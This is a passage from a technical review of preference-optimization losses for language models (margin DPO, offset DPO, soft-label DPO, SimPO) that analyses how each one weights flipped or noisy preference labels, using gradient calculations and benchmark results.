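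They explain the weakness of the margin loss with a pair that has a strength of 3 and a gap of 1. The model ranks this pair correctly, yet the margin loss is 2.13, and they suggest that such high losses could move the model away from correct predictions. But the gradient on that pair pushes the gap further up, with a weight of 0.88, so any harm would have to come through the effect of that push on other pairs.

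The three losses performed about equally when used to train the language model directly. Wang and colleagues built a DPO version of each and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length. The plain version scored 40.4%, the margin version 41.1% and the scaled version 41.0%, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, all three scored between 52.6% and 52.9%.

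The margin version barely tested margins, however, because Wang and colleagues selected a penalty coefficient of 0.001 for it. This coefficient is the $\beta$ of the implicit reward, so the two responses' log-probability ratios would have to differ by more than 1,000 to exceed a margin of 1. If the implicit reward gaps stay near zero, as seems likely, the gradient weights stay close to 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 for the three strengths. The margin then acts as a mild pair weight, giving the strongest ratings 1.3 times the weight of the weakest, compared with 3 times under the scaled loss.

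The data for these comparisons were unusually clean. Three to five people judged most pairs, on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. Wang and colleagues took the three most similar ratings for each pair and dropped the pair if these spanned more than two points. Otherwise they rounded the mean to the nearest whole number and dropped the pair if the result was zero. These rules remove every pair on which those three annotators disagreed about which response was better. Ratings with opposite signs span more than two points unless they are −1 and 1, and the mean of three ratings that include both −1 and 1 and no other value rounds to zero.

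One of their ablations comes close to testing the effect of noisy labels. They put back the pairs on which annotators' ratings were widely spread, about 10% of the total, and retrained with the scaled loss. The RewardBench score fell from 93.7 to 92.7, which cancelled the scaled loss's advantage over the plain loss. The scaled loss already gave these disputed pairs little weight. Ratings of −1, 3 and 3, or their mirror image, average to a strength of 2, and every other disputed combination gets a strength of 1 or drops out. In this experiment, giving disputed pairs low weights worked less well than removing them. However, this is only one comparison, and some of the disputes may have been honest differences of opinion.

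### Later work with strength ratings

NVIDIA kept the scaled loss for its next dataset. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses it to train reward models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, but cites the earlier comparison as the reason and provides no new evidence on the choice of loss.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) tested margins from human ratings in DPO. Two Llama models were trained on 36,299 HelpSteer3 pairs, with a margin proportional to the annotators' stated strength of preference. A separate reward model compared their answers with those of models trained with ordinary DPO on 800 prompts. The 1-billion-parameter model with the margin won 50.6% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from a tie. The 8-billion-parameter model won 54.8%, with a 95% interval from 51.4% to 58.2%. On a separate set of 400 prompts,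 the larger model won 58.1%.

Khorasani and colleagues' own method adds a scale $q$ that depends on the prompt:

$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{g - \tau k}{q}\right), \qquad \tfrac12 \le q \le 2$$

Here $\tau$ sets the size of the margins. To estimate $q$, they split the prompts into five parts and trained five preliminary models, each on four of the parts. Each model scored the pairs in the part left out of its training. They then trained a small network to predict $q$ from features of the prompt, with higher values where the preliminary models' score gaps fell short of the margin.

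Unlike a margin alone, this design can reduce the weight of a confident wrong label. A preliminary model that has not trained on a flipped pair will often favour the better response, so its gap will be negative and far below the margin. A high stated strength makes the shortfall larger, which raises the estimate of $q$ and flattens the loss. For a flipped pair with a gap of −2 and a margin of 3, raising $q$ from 1 to 2 cuts the gradient weight from 0.99 to 0.46, compared with 0.88 under the plain loss. But $q$ is the same for all pairs with the same prompt features, so the method can give less weight to a kind of prompt that often gets wrong labels but can't single out an isolated mistake. It also gives less weight to difficult prompts with correct labels, and Khorasani and colleagues caution that $q$ may reflect task difficulty or errors in the preliminary models.

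The strongest version also divides each response's log-probability ratio by its length. With this correction, the 8-billion-parameter model won 65.3% of comparisons against ordinary DPO on the 800 prompts, and 56.6% when $q$ was fixed at 1. The learned scale therefore helped considerably on ordinary data, but the experiment does not show whether it did so by discounting wrong labels.

### Does stated confidence fall where labels are wrong?

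Wang and colleagues argue that their scaled loss should be more robust to annotation errors, because people make more mistakes when a preference is slight than when it is strong. They offer this as a plausible side benefit and did not test it by flipping labels. Early in training, when the gaps are near zero, the argument has a simple mathematical form. If a fraction $n_k$ of pairs has strength $k$ and a fraction $\varepsilon_k$ of those labels is wrong, flipped pairs supply this share of the total push:

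$$\frac{\sum_k k\,n_k\,\varepsilon_k}{\sum_k k\,n_k}$$

The share is a weighted noise rate. It is lower than the ordinary noise rate if errors are concentrated among slight preferences, higher if they are concentrated among strong ones, and equal to it if errors are unrelated to preference strength.

Meta's evidence is consistent with the assumption but doesn't establish it. Meta reports that annotators agreed with each other more often on clearly different responses, but doesn't give the rates. Its reward models' accuracy also rose steeply with the rating. If a reward model's errors are independent of the annotators' errors, and it is right more often than wrong, the noise rate cannot exceed the rate at which model and label disagree. That rate is 6% for "significantly better" pairs on safety, 19% for such pairs on helpfulness, and about 45% for unsure pairs. The true noise rate on unsure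 pairs could be far lower if most of the disagreement comes from the model's own errors. These upper limits don't hold if the model has learned the annotators' systematic errors.

Asking the same people twice gives more direct evidence. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared responses that drew on a user's history and repeated 75 of the comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response again in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it "much better" and in 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The direction supports the assumption, but the sample is small. The 95% interval for the 15-point difference runs from about −7 to 37 points, assuming the comparisons are independent.

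Even among the strong preferences, about a quarter did not recur. If each participant had a fixed true preference and erred at the same rate both times, the figures would imply error rates of about 15% for "much better" and 29% for "slightly better". These are probably overestimates, because a second answer of "about the same" counts as a disagreement and people can change their minds.

Even if these rates are right, the protection is modest. In a dataset with equal numbers of the two ratings, flipped pairs would supply 22% of the early gradient under the plain loss, 21% with margins of 1 and 3, and 19% with pair weights of 1 and 3. Confidence would have to predict errors much better to make a large difference. With error rates of 2% and 40%, for example, the pair weights would cut the share from 21% to under 12%.

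In a much larger dataset, strong ratings seem almost perfectly reliable. Khorasani and colleagues took HelpSteer3 pairs with at least three annotators, set one annotator's judgement aside and kept the case if the others all agreed on direction. When the average strength of the others' ratings was between 1 and 1.5, the remaining annotator agreed with them 96.35% of the time. When it was higher, that annotator agreed with them in all 3,929 judgements.

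The perfect score is suspicious, because the filter NVIDIA used for the previous dataset would produce this pattern. It removed pairs whose ratings spanned more than two points. A pair with one dissenter could then remain only if the dissenter gave −1 and the others all gave 1, or the reverse, and those cases fall in the lowest group. If NVIDIA filtered HelpSteer3 in the same way, the 100% is a result of the filter and not evidence about strong ratings. Requiring the other annotators to agree also excludes many of the contested pairs on which errors are likely. Before any filtering, agreement on HelpSteer2's ratings was only moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.489 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

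Strength ratings can be unreliable. For *DesignPref* (2025), trained designers each compared 600 pairs of user-interface designs and said which they preferred and how strongly. Two designers gave the same four-way label, which combines preference and strength, only 38.6% of the time (kappa 0.114). Agreement was higher for the types of screen that received more strong ratings (correlation 0.774 across 20 types). This supports using strength to identify kinds of comparison with reliable labels, but it doesn't show that an individual designer's strong rating is more likely to be right.

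Two confident people can also disagree without either making a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds diverging preferences in about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair, and classifies the causes. For example, annotators who read an ambiguous request differently may strongly prefer different responses. Ratings from one person would then give a large margin or weight to whichever reading that person chose.

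### Confident mistakes

A method based on stated confidence fails most clearly when an annotator picks the worse response and marks it as strongly preferred. This can happen through an accidental click or a misjudgement. Under HelpSteer2's guidelines, annotators choose "much better" when one answer is correct and the other is not, so an annotator who follows them but mistakes the wrong answer for the correct one will give it the strongest preference. The slightest preferences are for responses that are equally correct and differ in minor points of style, where a wrong label does little harm.

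The next table compares the gradient weights on a flipped pair at the lowest and highest HelpSteer2 ratings. At a gap of −2 the model still ranks the better response higher, and at +2 it has learned the wrong label.

| Loss | Slight rating, gap −2 | Slight rating, gap +2 | Strong rating, gap −2 | Strong rating, gap +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Margin of 1 or 3 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
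| Pair weight of 1 or 3 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 2.64 | 0.36 |

The pair weight triples the push from a confident mistake at every gap, whereas the margin adds most of its push after the model has learned the error. If the gap moves freely at a speed equal to its gradient weight, it goes from −2 to +2 in 3.8 units of time with a pair weight of 3, and in 4.4 units with a margin of 3. In practice, the ratios between pairs matter more than these absolute speeds, because AdamW, the optimiser Wang and colleagues used, rescales its updates according to the recent size of the gradients.

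Wang and colleagues consider the large loss on strongly rated pairs an advantage. Their example is a pair with a strength of 3 and a gap of −3, where the plain loss is 3.0, the margin loss 6.0 and the scaled loss 9.1. They treat this as a drastic mistake by the model, which deserves a strong correction. But the loss is the same if the annotator made the mistake, and it then pushes the model strongly in the wrong direction.

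A second judgement can often catch a slip. In HelpSteer2, if one annotator rates a pair 3 and two others rate it −3, the spread is six points and the filter removes the pair. If a fourth annotator also gives −3, the three matching ratings determine the label and the slip has no effect. For its safety data, Meta instead had annotators record whether each response was safe, and excluded every pair in which the chosen response was unsafe and the rejected one was safe. Both checks remove or correct the pair before training, so they help whichever loss developers use.

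They are less effective against mistakes that annotators share. HelpSteer2's annotators were told to search the internet when they were unsure whether an answer was correct, but they may not doubt a fluent wrong answer. If all three mistake it for the correct one and rate it "much better", the spread is zero and the flipped pair enters training with the largest margin or weight.

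## Offset DPO and soft labels: quality scores inside the DPO loss

Annotators sort preference pairs into three or four levels of preference strength. A sentiment classifier, a reward model or an AI judge can instead give each response a numerical score, and the difference between two scores measures preference strength on a finer scale. Offset DPO turns that difference into a margin and subtracts it from the gap. Geometric-averaged DPO turns the difference into a probability and uses that probability to scale the gap. The offset DPO experiments include no deliberately flipped labels, and the geometric-averaged DPO experiments include only one small test with them.

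### From random scores to an offset

Amini and colleagues derive their loss by adding Gumbel error to each response's score. Let $s_c$ and $s_r$ be the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, so that $g = s_c - s_r$, and let $R_c$ and $R_r$ be the same rewards with the error added. A Gumbel variable located at $s$ falls below $t$ with probability $\exp(-e^{s-t})$. If the chosen response's noisy score is $t$, this formula gives the chance that the rejected response's score is lower. Averaging over all values of $t$ gives

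$$P(R_c > R_r) = \int e^{s_c-t}\exp\!\big(-e^{-t}(e^{s_c}+e^{s_r})\big)\,dt = \frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_c}+e^{s_r}} = \sigma(g)$$

which is the Bradley-Terry model. Requiring the chosen response to win by more than $m$ is the same as adding $m$ to the rejected response's score before the comparison. The probability then becomes $\sigma(g-m)$, and its negative logarithm is the offset DPO loss.

The difference between the two Gumbel errors follows a logistic distribution with a scale of 1. Its variance is about 3.3, not 1 as Amini and colleagues state, so an offset of 1 is a little over half a standard deviation of the noise.

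An older method for a different task leads to the same formula. Gimpel and Smith (2010), in *Softmax-Margin CRFs*, trained models that predict whole structures, such as a sequence of labels for a sentence. Their softmax-margin loss builds a task-specific cost into ordinary likelihood training by raising the score of each wrong output by its cost, so that the model has to beat costly mistakes by more. With only two responses, where choosing the rejected one has cost $c$, the loss is

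$$-\log\frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_c}+e^{s_r+c}} = -\log\sigma(g-c)$$

Unlike the cost, the offset can be negative.

Offset DPO sets the offset from the two responses' quality scores:

$$m = \alpha\, f\big(\text{score}(x,y_c)-\text{score}(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $f$ is an increasing function and $\alpha$ sets how much the scores affect the loss. With $\alpha=0$, it is plain DPO. The scores can come from a classifier or from people, and Lambert notes that collecting them can make labelling harder.

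### What the logarithm does

In their main experiments, Amini and colleagues set $\alpha=1$ and use the logarithm for $f$. If the score difference is $d$, the offset is $\log d$ and the loss simplifies to

$$L = -\log\sigma(g-\log d) = \log\big(1+d\,e^{-g}\big)$$

The gradient weight is $d/(d+e^{g})$, which equals $d/(1+d)$ at the start of training, when the gap $g$ is zero. At that point, a score difference $d$ of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.09, a difference of 1 gives 0.5, and a difference of 6 gives 0.86, while plain DPO gives 0.5 in every case.

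When the score difference is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so the pair gets a weaker push than under DPO. With a difference of 0.1, the offset is −2.3, and the chosen response's implicit reward can be up to 2.3 lower than the rejected one's before the loss exceeds 0.69. A flipped pair therefore gets some protection if its score difference is below 1, but a stronger push than under DPO if the difference is above 1.

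This boundary depends on the units of the score. On a seven-point scale with whole-number ratings, two unequal ratings differ by at least 1, so no offset is negative. Dividing the same ratings by 6 would subtract 1.8 from every offset and leave none above zero. The ranking of the pairs would stay the same, but no flipped pair would get a stronger push than under DPO. Rescaling also changes the balance between pairs. At a gap of zero, a pair with the largest rating difference has 1.7 times the weight of a pair with the smallest difference on the original scale, and 3.5 times on the rescaled one.

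$\log d$ is also defined only when the score difference $d$ is positive. If an independent scorer prefers the rejected response, developers would have to drop the pair, reverse its label or use another function. Amini and colleagues avoid the problem by taking the label and the offset from the same scores.

### Sentiment, toxicity and summaries

In their first experiment, Amini and colleagues trained GPT2-Large, a small language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The model wrote two continuations for each prompt, and a sentiment classifier's scores determined both the label and the offset. They treated this classifier as the ground truth, so no label was wrong by that standard.

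The scoring rule gives negative reviews between 0 and 0.5 and positive ones between 1.5 and 2. The scores of two reviews with the same sentiment therefore differ by at most 0.5, and the pair's gradient weight starts at one third or less. The scores of a positive and a negative review differ by between 1 and 2, so the weight starts between 0.5 and 0.67. The logarithm thus mainly lowers the weight of pairs with similar scores and only slightly raises the weight of pairs with clearly different ones.

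For each dataset size, Amini and colleagues trained each method with 14 values of $\beta$ and sampled from every trained model twice. They compared the resulting 28 points per method on the average probability of positive sentiment and on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model had drifted from its starting point. The Pareto front contains the points that no other point beats on both measures.

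| Task and model | Preference pairs | Share of the Pareto front from offset DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews, GPT2-Large | 5,000 | 100% |
| | 7,500 | 66% |
| | 10,000 | 100% |
| Lower toxicity, GPT-neo-2.7B | 8,000 | 100% |
| | 9,000 | 100% |
| | 10,000 | 57% |

A method's share of the front doesn't measure the size of its lead, so the averages at $\beta=0.5$ are more informative. With 7,500 pairs, offset DPO averaged a reward of 0.87 at a divergence of 3.1, while DPO averaged 0.83 at 4.1. SLiC-HF, which requires the same margin for every pair, averaged 0.81 at 3.6, and none of its runs was on the front at any dataset size. SLiC-HF also uses a different loss from offset DPO, so its result can't isolate the effect of fixing the margin.

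The toxicity experiment used prompts chosen to provoke toxic continuations. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced toxicity, while offset DPO cut it almost in half. With 10,000 pairs, the gap between them was much smaller, so offset DPO's advantage may partly reflect a difference in how quickly the two methods learn.

For summarisation, Amini and colleagues fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J-6B on Reddit posts with human quality ratings on a seven-point scale. The offsets in this experiment run from 0 to 1.8, so no pair gets a weaker push than under DPO. GPT-4 compared the two models' summaries directly on 100 test posts. Sampling temperature controls how random the output is, and at zero the model always picks the most probable word.

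| Sampling temperature | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset DPO's win rate over DPO | 51% | 50% | 62% | 48% | 57% |

With 100 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so only the 62% is clearly above an even split. Even if the methods were equally good, at least one of five independent comparisons would be that lopsided about one time in ten. Against human-written summaries, offset DPO had a higher average win rate than DPO at every temperature, and Amini and colleagues call the difference significant at temperatures 0 and 0.5. The results on summaries are the only ones in which people supplied the scores, and they suggest a small benefit at most.

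Two ablations used the film reviews again. The first, with 5,000 pairs, compared three offset functions: the logarithm of the score difference, the plain difference, and the difference between the two scores' logarithms. All three beat DPO overall. Models reached a reward of about 0.8 at a divergence of 0.4 with the logarithm of the difference, and at a divergence of about 1 with the plain difference. The difference between logarithms fell in between. Only the logarithm of the difference can produce a negative offset, so giving near-ties less weight may be part of its advantage, although it also produces smaller positive offsets than the plain difference.

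The second ablation varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 with 7,500 pairs and $\beta$ fixed at 0.5. Larger values tended to give higher rewards and more drift from the starting model. The highest rewards came at $\alpha=1$, the largest value tested, so the best setting may be higher.

None of these experiments uses flipped labels, and neither does the SLiC-HF comparison in the paper's appendices. The results show that score differences provide useful information when the labels match the scores. To see how the offset behaves when the labels are wrong, we have to work from the loss itself.

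### Scaling the gap by a soft label

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses quality information as a multiplier. A soft label $\hat p$ estimates the probability that the chosen response is better, from 0.5 for a tie to 1 for certainty. Inside the loss, the method replaces the probability of the chosen response with a geometric average of both responses' probabilities, $\pi(y_c)^{\hat p}\,\pi(y_r)^{1-\hat p}$. It does the reverse for the rejected response and ignores the normalising constants. The exponents combine into a single factor on the gap:

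$$L = -\log\sigma\big((2\hat p-1)\,g\big)$$

The gradient weight is $(2\hat p-1)\,\sigma\big(-(2\hat p-1)g\big)$. A tie has no influence at any gap, and a certain label gives plain DPO.

If the quality scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, a score difference $d$ corresponds to $\hat p=\sigma(d)$, so we can compare the two methods on the same flipped pair. At gaps of −2, 0 and +2, plain DPO's weights are 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12.

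| Score difference | Offset $\log d$, at gaps of −2, 0 and +2 | Soft label $\sigma(d)$, at gaps of −2, 0 and +2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.42, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.03, 0.02, 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.88, 0.50, 0.12 | 0.33, 0.23, 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.98, 0.86, 0.45 | 0.88, 0.50, 0.12 |

When a pair's scores are nearly equal, the soft label almost removes the push, even if the model strongly contradicts the label, while the offset leaves about half of DPO's push. When the label is confident, the soft label leaves the push at DPO's level and the offset raises it. The soft label is therefore safer when the scores are badly wrong, although it offers no more protection than plain DPO.

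Scaling the gap has a less obvious side effect. Suppose that a group of equivalent comparisons shares one gap and one soft label, and that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is flipped. Correct and wrong labels then balance at

$$\frac{1}{2\hat p-1}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $\hat p=0.75$, the best gap is 2.77, twice the 1.39 of plain DPO. A less confident label slows training but raises the gap at which training would eventually stop. Weighting the whole loss instead would leave the best gap at 1.39.

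### A test with flipped labels

The experiments on geometric averaging used soft labels derived from the answer probabilities of a large version of PaLM 2, as in Lee and colleagues' work. Ordinary DPO used hard labels derived from the same probabilities. On clean labels, the soft version beat DPO by 2.3 to 2.7 points on four tasks: Reddit summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and everyday plans such as seeing a film.

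The noise test covered only the planning task, where a smaller PaLM 2 was trained on about 60,000 pairs. The flips were symmetric. For the soft version, a flip turned $\hat p$ into $1-\hat p$, so a confident correct label became an equally confident wrong one. Conservative DPO, which mixes the losses for both possible labels, used the same soft labels. The table gives win rates against plans by the large PaLM 2, which was also the judge.

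| Share of labels flipped | DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric-averaged DPO | Lead over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 83.0% | 73.4% | 84.3% | 1.3 |
| 20% | 81.5% | 71.7% | 82.8% | 1.3 |
| 30% | 79.6% | 70.6% | 81.1% | 1.5 |

Geometric-averaged DPO had the highest win rate at every noise rate, but its lead over DPO did not grow as labels got worse. With 30% of labels flipped, its win rate was 4.4 points lower than with clean labels, while DPO's was 3.6 points lower. If soft labels had protected against the flips, DPO should have lost more. The lead of geometric-averaged DPO seems to come from an advantage that soft labels already had on clean data.

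These differences are small for a test with 861 prompts and one training run per setting. A lead of 1.3 points is 11 prompts. The two methods also used different values of $\beta$, 0.1 for DPO and 0.3 for the soft version. After each run, the experimenters kept whichever of four late checkpoints the judge rated best, which could hide some of the damage from overfitting to wrong labels.

A second version of the test averaged the soft labels over the possible flips. Geometric-averaged DPO then scored 84.6%, 83.0% and 81.8% as noise rose, which widened its lead over DPO slightly. But this averaging appears to replace $\hat p$ with $(1-\varepsilon)\hat p+\varepsilon(1-\hat p)$, which moves each label closer to 0.5 without reversing any when $\varepsilon$ is below one half. DPO still trained on reversed labels, so the comparison favours geometric-averaged DPO.

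The result holds because symmetric flips are unrelated to confidence and reverse the soft label's direction without changing its strength. Scaling the gap therefore can't lower the flipped pairs' share of the gradient at the start of training, and the same is true of pair weights from annotators' ratings.

### When label and score err together

Wrong labels often come from wrong scores. If a judge scores the worse response higher, that response becomes the chosen one, and the mistaken score gap also sets the offset or the soft label. The damage depends on whether the judge's errors are random or systematic.

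When random error reverses a pair, the recorded score difference is usually small. Suppose that the better response leads by 1 and that the judge's error in the score difference is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The judge then reverses 16% of such pairs. The reversed pairs have an average recorded difference of 0.5, compared with 1.3 for the correctly ordered ones, because an error large enough to reverse a pair rarely exceeds the true lead by much. At the start of training, reversed pairs supply 16% of the total gradient weight under plain DPO, 13% with the score difference as the offset, 10% with its logarithm as the offset and 8% with soft labels.

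When a judge's errors are systematic, mislabelled pairs can get more weight than correct ones. Suppose a judge adds 3 points to the longer response. A long response that is worse by 1 now wins by 2, and the logarithmic offset gives this flipped pair a starting weight of 0.67. A short response that is better by 4 wins by only 1 and gets a weight of 0.5. The correctly labelled pair gets less weight even though its true quality difference is four times as large. Soft labels produce the same ordering, with weights of 0.38 for the flipped pair and 0.23 for the correct one.

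The judge's confidence may not reveal such errors. PaLM 2's soft labels for the original Reddit and Anthropic pairs were mostly close to 0.5 or above 0.95, though the harmlessness data had more in between. Above 0.95, the gap keeps at least 90% of its size, so a wrong soft label is almost as strong as a wrong hard label. PaLM 2 and human judges disagreed on 161 of 861 pairs of everyday plans, though some of those disagreements will be human mistakes or differences of taste.

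The outcome is better when the score comes from a different source than the label. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, reach offset DPO's form by another route. They add a rating $\hat r$ to the reward that the policy should maximise, with a coefficient $\beta_1$ that is smaller the more they trust the ratings. The best policy and the resulting loss are

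$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}+\frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta_1}\right), \qquad L=-\log\sigma\!\left(g-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\Delta\hat r\right)$$

where $\Delta\hat r$ is the chosen response's rating minus the rejected one's. The labels teach the model $r$, and the rating enters the policy directly. A wrong rating therefore distorts the policy even if the model learns $r$ perfectly.

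This offset has no logarithm and keeps its sign, so it is negative when an independent rating favours the response labelled as worse. Suppose $\beta=\beta_1$ and the label is flipped on a pair whose better response is rated 2 points higher. The offset is then −2, which lowers the push to 0.50 at a gap of −2 and to 0.02 at a gap of +2. If the label instead came from a faulty rating that put the worse response 2 points ahead, the offset would be +2 and the push would rise to 0.98 and 0.50 at the same two gaps.

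A signed offset also removes the extra influence that a fixed margin gives to a wrong label. If the better response's rating lead contributes $a$ to the offset, a correct label has an offset of $a$ and a flipped one has $-a$. Let $d$ now be the model's score for the better response minus its score for the worse one. The influence of the flip is then $\sigma(a-d)+\sigma(d-a)$, which is always 1, as in plain DPO.

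A second loss by Viano and colleagues treats the label and the rating as separate pieces of evidence:

$$L=-\log\sigma(g)+\frac{(\Delta\hat r-g)^2}{2V}$$

The first term is the DPO loss, and the second pulls the gap towards the rating difference, more strongly when the assumed variance $V$ of the ratings is small. With $V=1$, a flipped label and a correct rating difference of −2, the loss is lowest at a gap of −1.23, so the model still favours the better response. If the rating difference is also wrong, at +2, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.11, and the model favours the worse response. The derivation assumes that the rating and label are independent given the prompt and responses, which is false when one judge's score determines both.

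Viano and colleagues report that their methods tolerate some inaccuracy in the ratings, both in theory and in experiments. Their theory assumes that the labels follow the annotator's true reward through the Bradley-Terry model, so an error in a rating does not cause an error in the label. This assumption fits a dataset in which people choose the preferred response and a separate model provides the ratings, but not the data in Amini and colleagues' experiments, where the labels and ratings came from the same scores.

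## SimPO: one fixed target margin for every pair

Offset DPO needs a quality score for every response, but SimPO (simple preference optimization) needs only the labels because it subtracts the same constant, $\gamma$, from the gap of every pair. Since $\gamma$ is the same for doubtful and certain labels, any protection against flipped pairs would have to come from better generalisation. The experiments that vary $\gamma$ measure chat quality and overfitting in general on ordinary preference data, without deliberately flipped labels, so they don't measure resistance to label errors.

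### A score without a reference model

Meng and colleagues score a response by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant $\beta$:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x), \qquad L = -\log\sigma(g-\gamma)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. Every added token lowers a response's total log-probability, so without dividing by length, the model would have to inflate the probability of a long chosen response to lift it above a short rejected one.

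SimPO drops DPO's reference model because a trained model generates text without one. DPO can give the chosen response the higher implicit reward while the model still assigns the rejected response a higher probability. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs after DPO training. Leaving out the reference model also cut training time by roughly 20% and peak memory by about 10%.

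But the reference model also sets a separate margin for each pair. Rearranging the DPO loss gives

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi(y_r\mid x)}-\gamma_{\text{ref}}\right), \qquad \gamma_{\text{ref}}=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}$$

Flipping the label changes the sign of DPO's margin, $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$, whereas SimPO's $\gamma$ stays positive. DPO's margin therefore behaves like the signed offset of Viano and colleagues, and the influence of a flip on the gradient is always 1. With SimPO, the influence of a flip on a pair with equal scores is 1.15 when $\gamma$ is 0.3 and 1.66 when it is 1.6, the smallest and largest values of $\gamma$ in Meng and colleagues' main experiments.

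Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, argue that the reference model's margins vary so little that a constant can replace them. They tracked the log-ratio in $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ while training Pythia-1B with DPO and found that it stayed within a fairly narrow range. However, they plotted averages over batches, which hide differences between individual pairs. They also derive SimPO's basic reward by replacing DPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model with a bonus for randomness in the output. This derivation does not produce the length normalisation or the margin, which they describe as empirical additions.

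### What gamma demands from one pair

Suppose $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$. A chosen response of 100 tokens has a total log-probability of −90, and a rejected response of 150 tokens has −165. The averages are −0.9 and −1.1 per token, so the gap is 2 × 0.2, or 0.4. The loss is 1.04 and the gradient weight is 0.65.

To meet the margin, the chosen response's average must exceed the rejected one's by $\gamma/\beta$, or 0.5. The chosen response's tokens would then be 1.65 times as probable as the rejected one's, on a geometric average. The pair could reach this gap if the chosen response's average rose to −0.6, if the rejected one's fell to −1.4, or if both fell, to −1.2 and −1.7. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) points out that SimPO's loss widens the difference without directly controlling either probability.

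SimPO's $\gamma$ is an ordinary margin, so training keeps widening the gap after it reaches $\gamma$, despite the name "target". The gradient weight is still one half when the gap equals $\gamma$. Huang and colleagues describe SimPO's strong push as lasting until the per-token difference reaches $\gamma/\beta$, which is better read as the point where the push has dropped to half its maximum.

If the label in the example is flipped, the gap starts at −0.4 and the weight is 0.80, compared with 0.65 for the correct label. DPO would start both at 0.50. SimPO therefore gives flipped pairs more weight than correctly labelled ones from the first step if the starting model already tends to assign higher probability to better responses. It also sets the same target margin for near-ties as for clear-cut pairs, even though there is little reason to separate the responses in a near-tie.

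Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5. Those ranges allow per-token differences from 0.2 to 0.75. The settings they used spread more widely:

| Training setup | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Difference per token | Ratio of token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.23 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.13 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
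| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.75 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, relabelled data | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.35 |

The last row has the largest $\gamma$ but the second-smallest demand per token. Its high $\beta$ also changes which pairs dominate training. Fan and colleagues explain that a larger $\beta$ strengthens the gradient on pairs that the model ranks against their labels and suppresses it on pairs that are already well separated. For example, the model might favour the better response by 0.2 per token in a flipped pair and correctly rank a clean pair by 0.8. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, the gradient on the per-token difference is 2.3 times as large for the flipped pair as for the clean one. With $\beta=10$ and $\gamma=3$, it is about 150 times as large.

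### SimPO, DPO and IPO on chat benchmarks

Meng and colleagues compared the methods on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. In the "Base" setups, they first trained a base model to follow instructions and then used the public preference dataset UltraFeedback. In the "Instruct" setups, they started from a released chat model and had it write five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. Another model, PairRM, scored the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became the preference pair. Each cell in the next table gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the win rate on Arena-Hard.

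| Training setup | Starting model | IPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 8.4 / 1.3 | 11.8 / 7.5 | 15.1 / 10.4 | 21.5 / 16.6 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 17.1 / 12.6 | 20.3 / 16.2 | 26.8 / 16.3 | 32.1 / 21.0 |
| Llama-3-Base | 6.2 / 3.3 | 14.4 / 17.8 | 18.2 / 15.9 | 22.0 / 23.4 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 26.0 / 22.3 | 35.6 / 30.5 | 40.3 / 32.6 | 44.7 / 33.8 |

SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points and IPO by 7.6 to 11.8 points on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, it led DPO by 1.2 to 7.5 points, and the 95% intervals overlap in the Llama-3-Instruct setup. SimPO also had more chances to benefit from hyperparameter selection, because trying every combination of the listed values would take 48 runs per setup for SimPO, 16 for IPO and 12 for DPO.

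The comparison with IPO gives little evidence about whether a finite target is worse than an open-ended margin, because SimPO differs from IPO in its length normalisation and lack of a reference model as well as in the shape of its loss.

### Margin or length normalisation?

Meng and colleagues removed each component from SimPO in turn and also added each one to DPO. These are the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

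| Loss | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
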